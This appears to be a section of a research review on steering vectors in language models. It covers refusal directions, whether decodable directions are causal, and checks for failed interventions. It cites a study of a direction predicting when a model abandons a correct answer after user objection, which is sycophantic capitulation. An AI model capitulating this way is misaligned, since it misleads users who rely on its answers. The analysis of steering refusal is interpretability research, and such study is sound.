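Many different vectors can cause the same refusals. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared three in each of two models. One was a difference of means, and the other two were trained to produce the desired replies. Their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same connections in later layers. About a tenth of a model's connections recovered 85% of the steering effect, and the set identified for one vector also worked for the others.

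A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a cosine of $a$ with the direction that affects refusal, and the remaining parts of the vectors are orthogonal to each other. Any two vectors then have a cosine of $a^2$, which is also the share of each vector's squared length that affects refusal. Cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 would mean that 58% to 90% of a vector's squared length doesn't affect refusal. A refusal count doesn't show what that part represents, but that part still affects every score when a researcher uses the vector for detection.

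Different vectors can also produce the same outcome. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, two nearly unrelated vectors caused the same change in the first word of the reply, because a refusal opening only has to become more likely than other openings. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, strong steering hid most of the differences between the directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent refusal directions in the same model and showed that perpendicular directions can influence each other in later layers. A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that two directions have separate effects.

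Wang, Miehling and colleagues obtained effective directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts with three methods in Qwen and two of those methods in Llama. These directions had little influence on refusals caused by an instruction to decline everything. This is some evidence that the directions are specific to safety and don't control every kind of refusal. But it doesn't show that they represent harm, since a strong instruction may outweigh them. Even sets of five directions computed from refusing and agreeing replies to harmless questions didn't reliably control the instructed refusals.

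### Readable directions that change nothing

Sometimes a vector predicts a property well, but changing the vector has no effect. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer after a user objects. They then removed that direction and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

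| Model | AUROC | Change in wrong switches (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The Llama direction predicted the behaviour better than chance but had no detectable role in causing it, and the interval rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for the smallest model is less clear because its interval includes an effect of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that directions that predict behaviour better are more likely to affect it, though three models are weak evidence for that pattern.

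Even a very readable direction may fail this test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in a Gemma model that indicated whether an earlier gain or loss was final. The direction worked on new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, added vectors for mathematical concepts while a model wrote. The text then scored higher along the same vector, but a judge model did not rate the concept as more present, so checking only the vector's own score would have made the steering look successful.

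Some readable directions do affect a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a direction for truth changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%. Whether a readable direction has a causal role should be tested for each model and property.

A failed intervention has several possible explanations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found no effect from small interventions along a direction that identified true statements perfectly, but in one of its models the rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the test could only have detected an increase. For harm, the clearest case is Codestral-Mamba, a code-writing model that seldom refuses anything. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) could separate harmful from harmless prompts in the model's activations with an AUROC of 1.00, yet adding a refusal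 direction never made the model refuse. At low strength nothing changed, and at high strength the output became incoherent before any refusal appeared. The model had learned little refusal behaviour for the vector to trigger, so the failure is not evidence that it lacks a representation of harm.

Before interpreting a vector's lack of effect, a researcher can check that the intervention is able to change the outcome at all. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) specified such a check in advance for an experiment on how models arrive at answers. The check failed, so the paper draws no causal conclusion in either direction. For a harm vector, a suitable check would be to replace the activations for a harmless request with those for a plainly harmful one, at the same layer and tokens. If even that doesn't change the model's answer about harm, the vector's lack of effect is uninformative.
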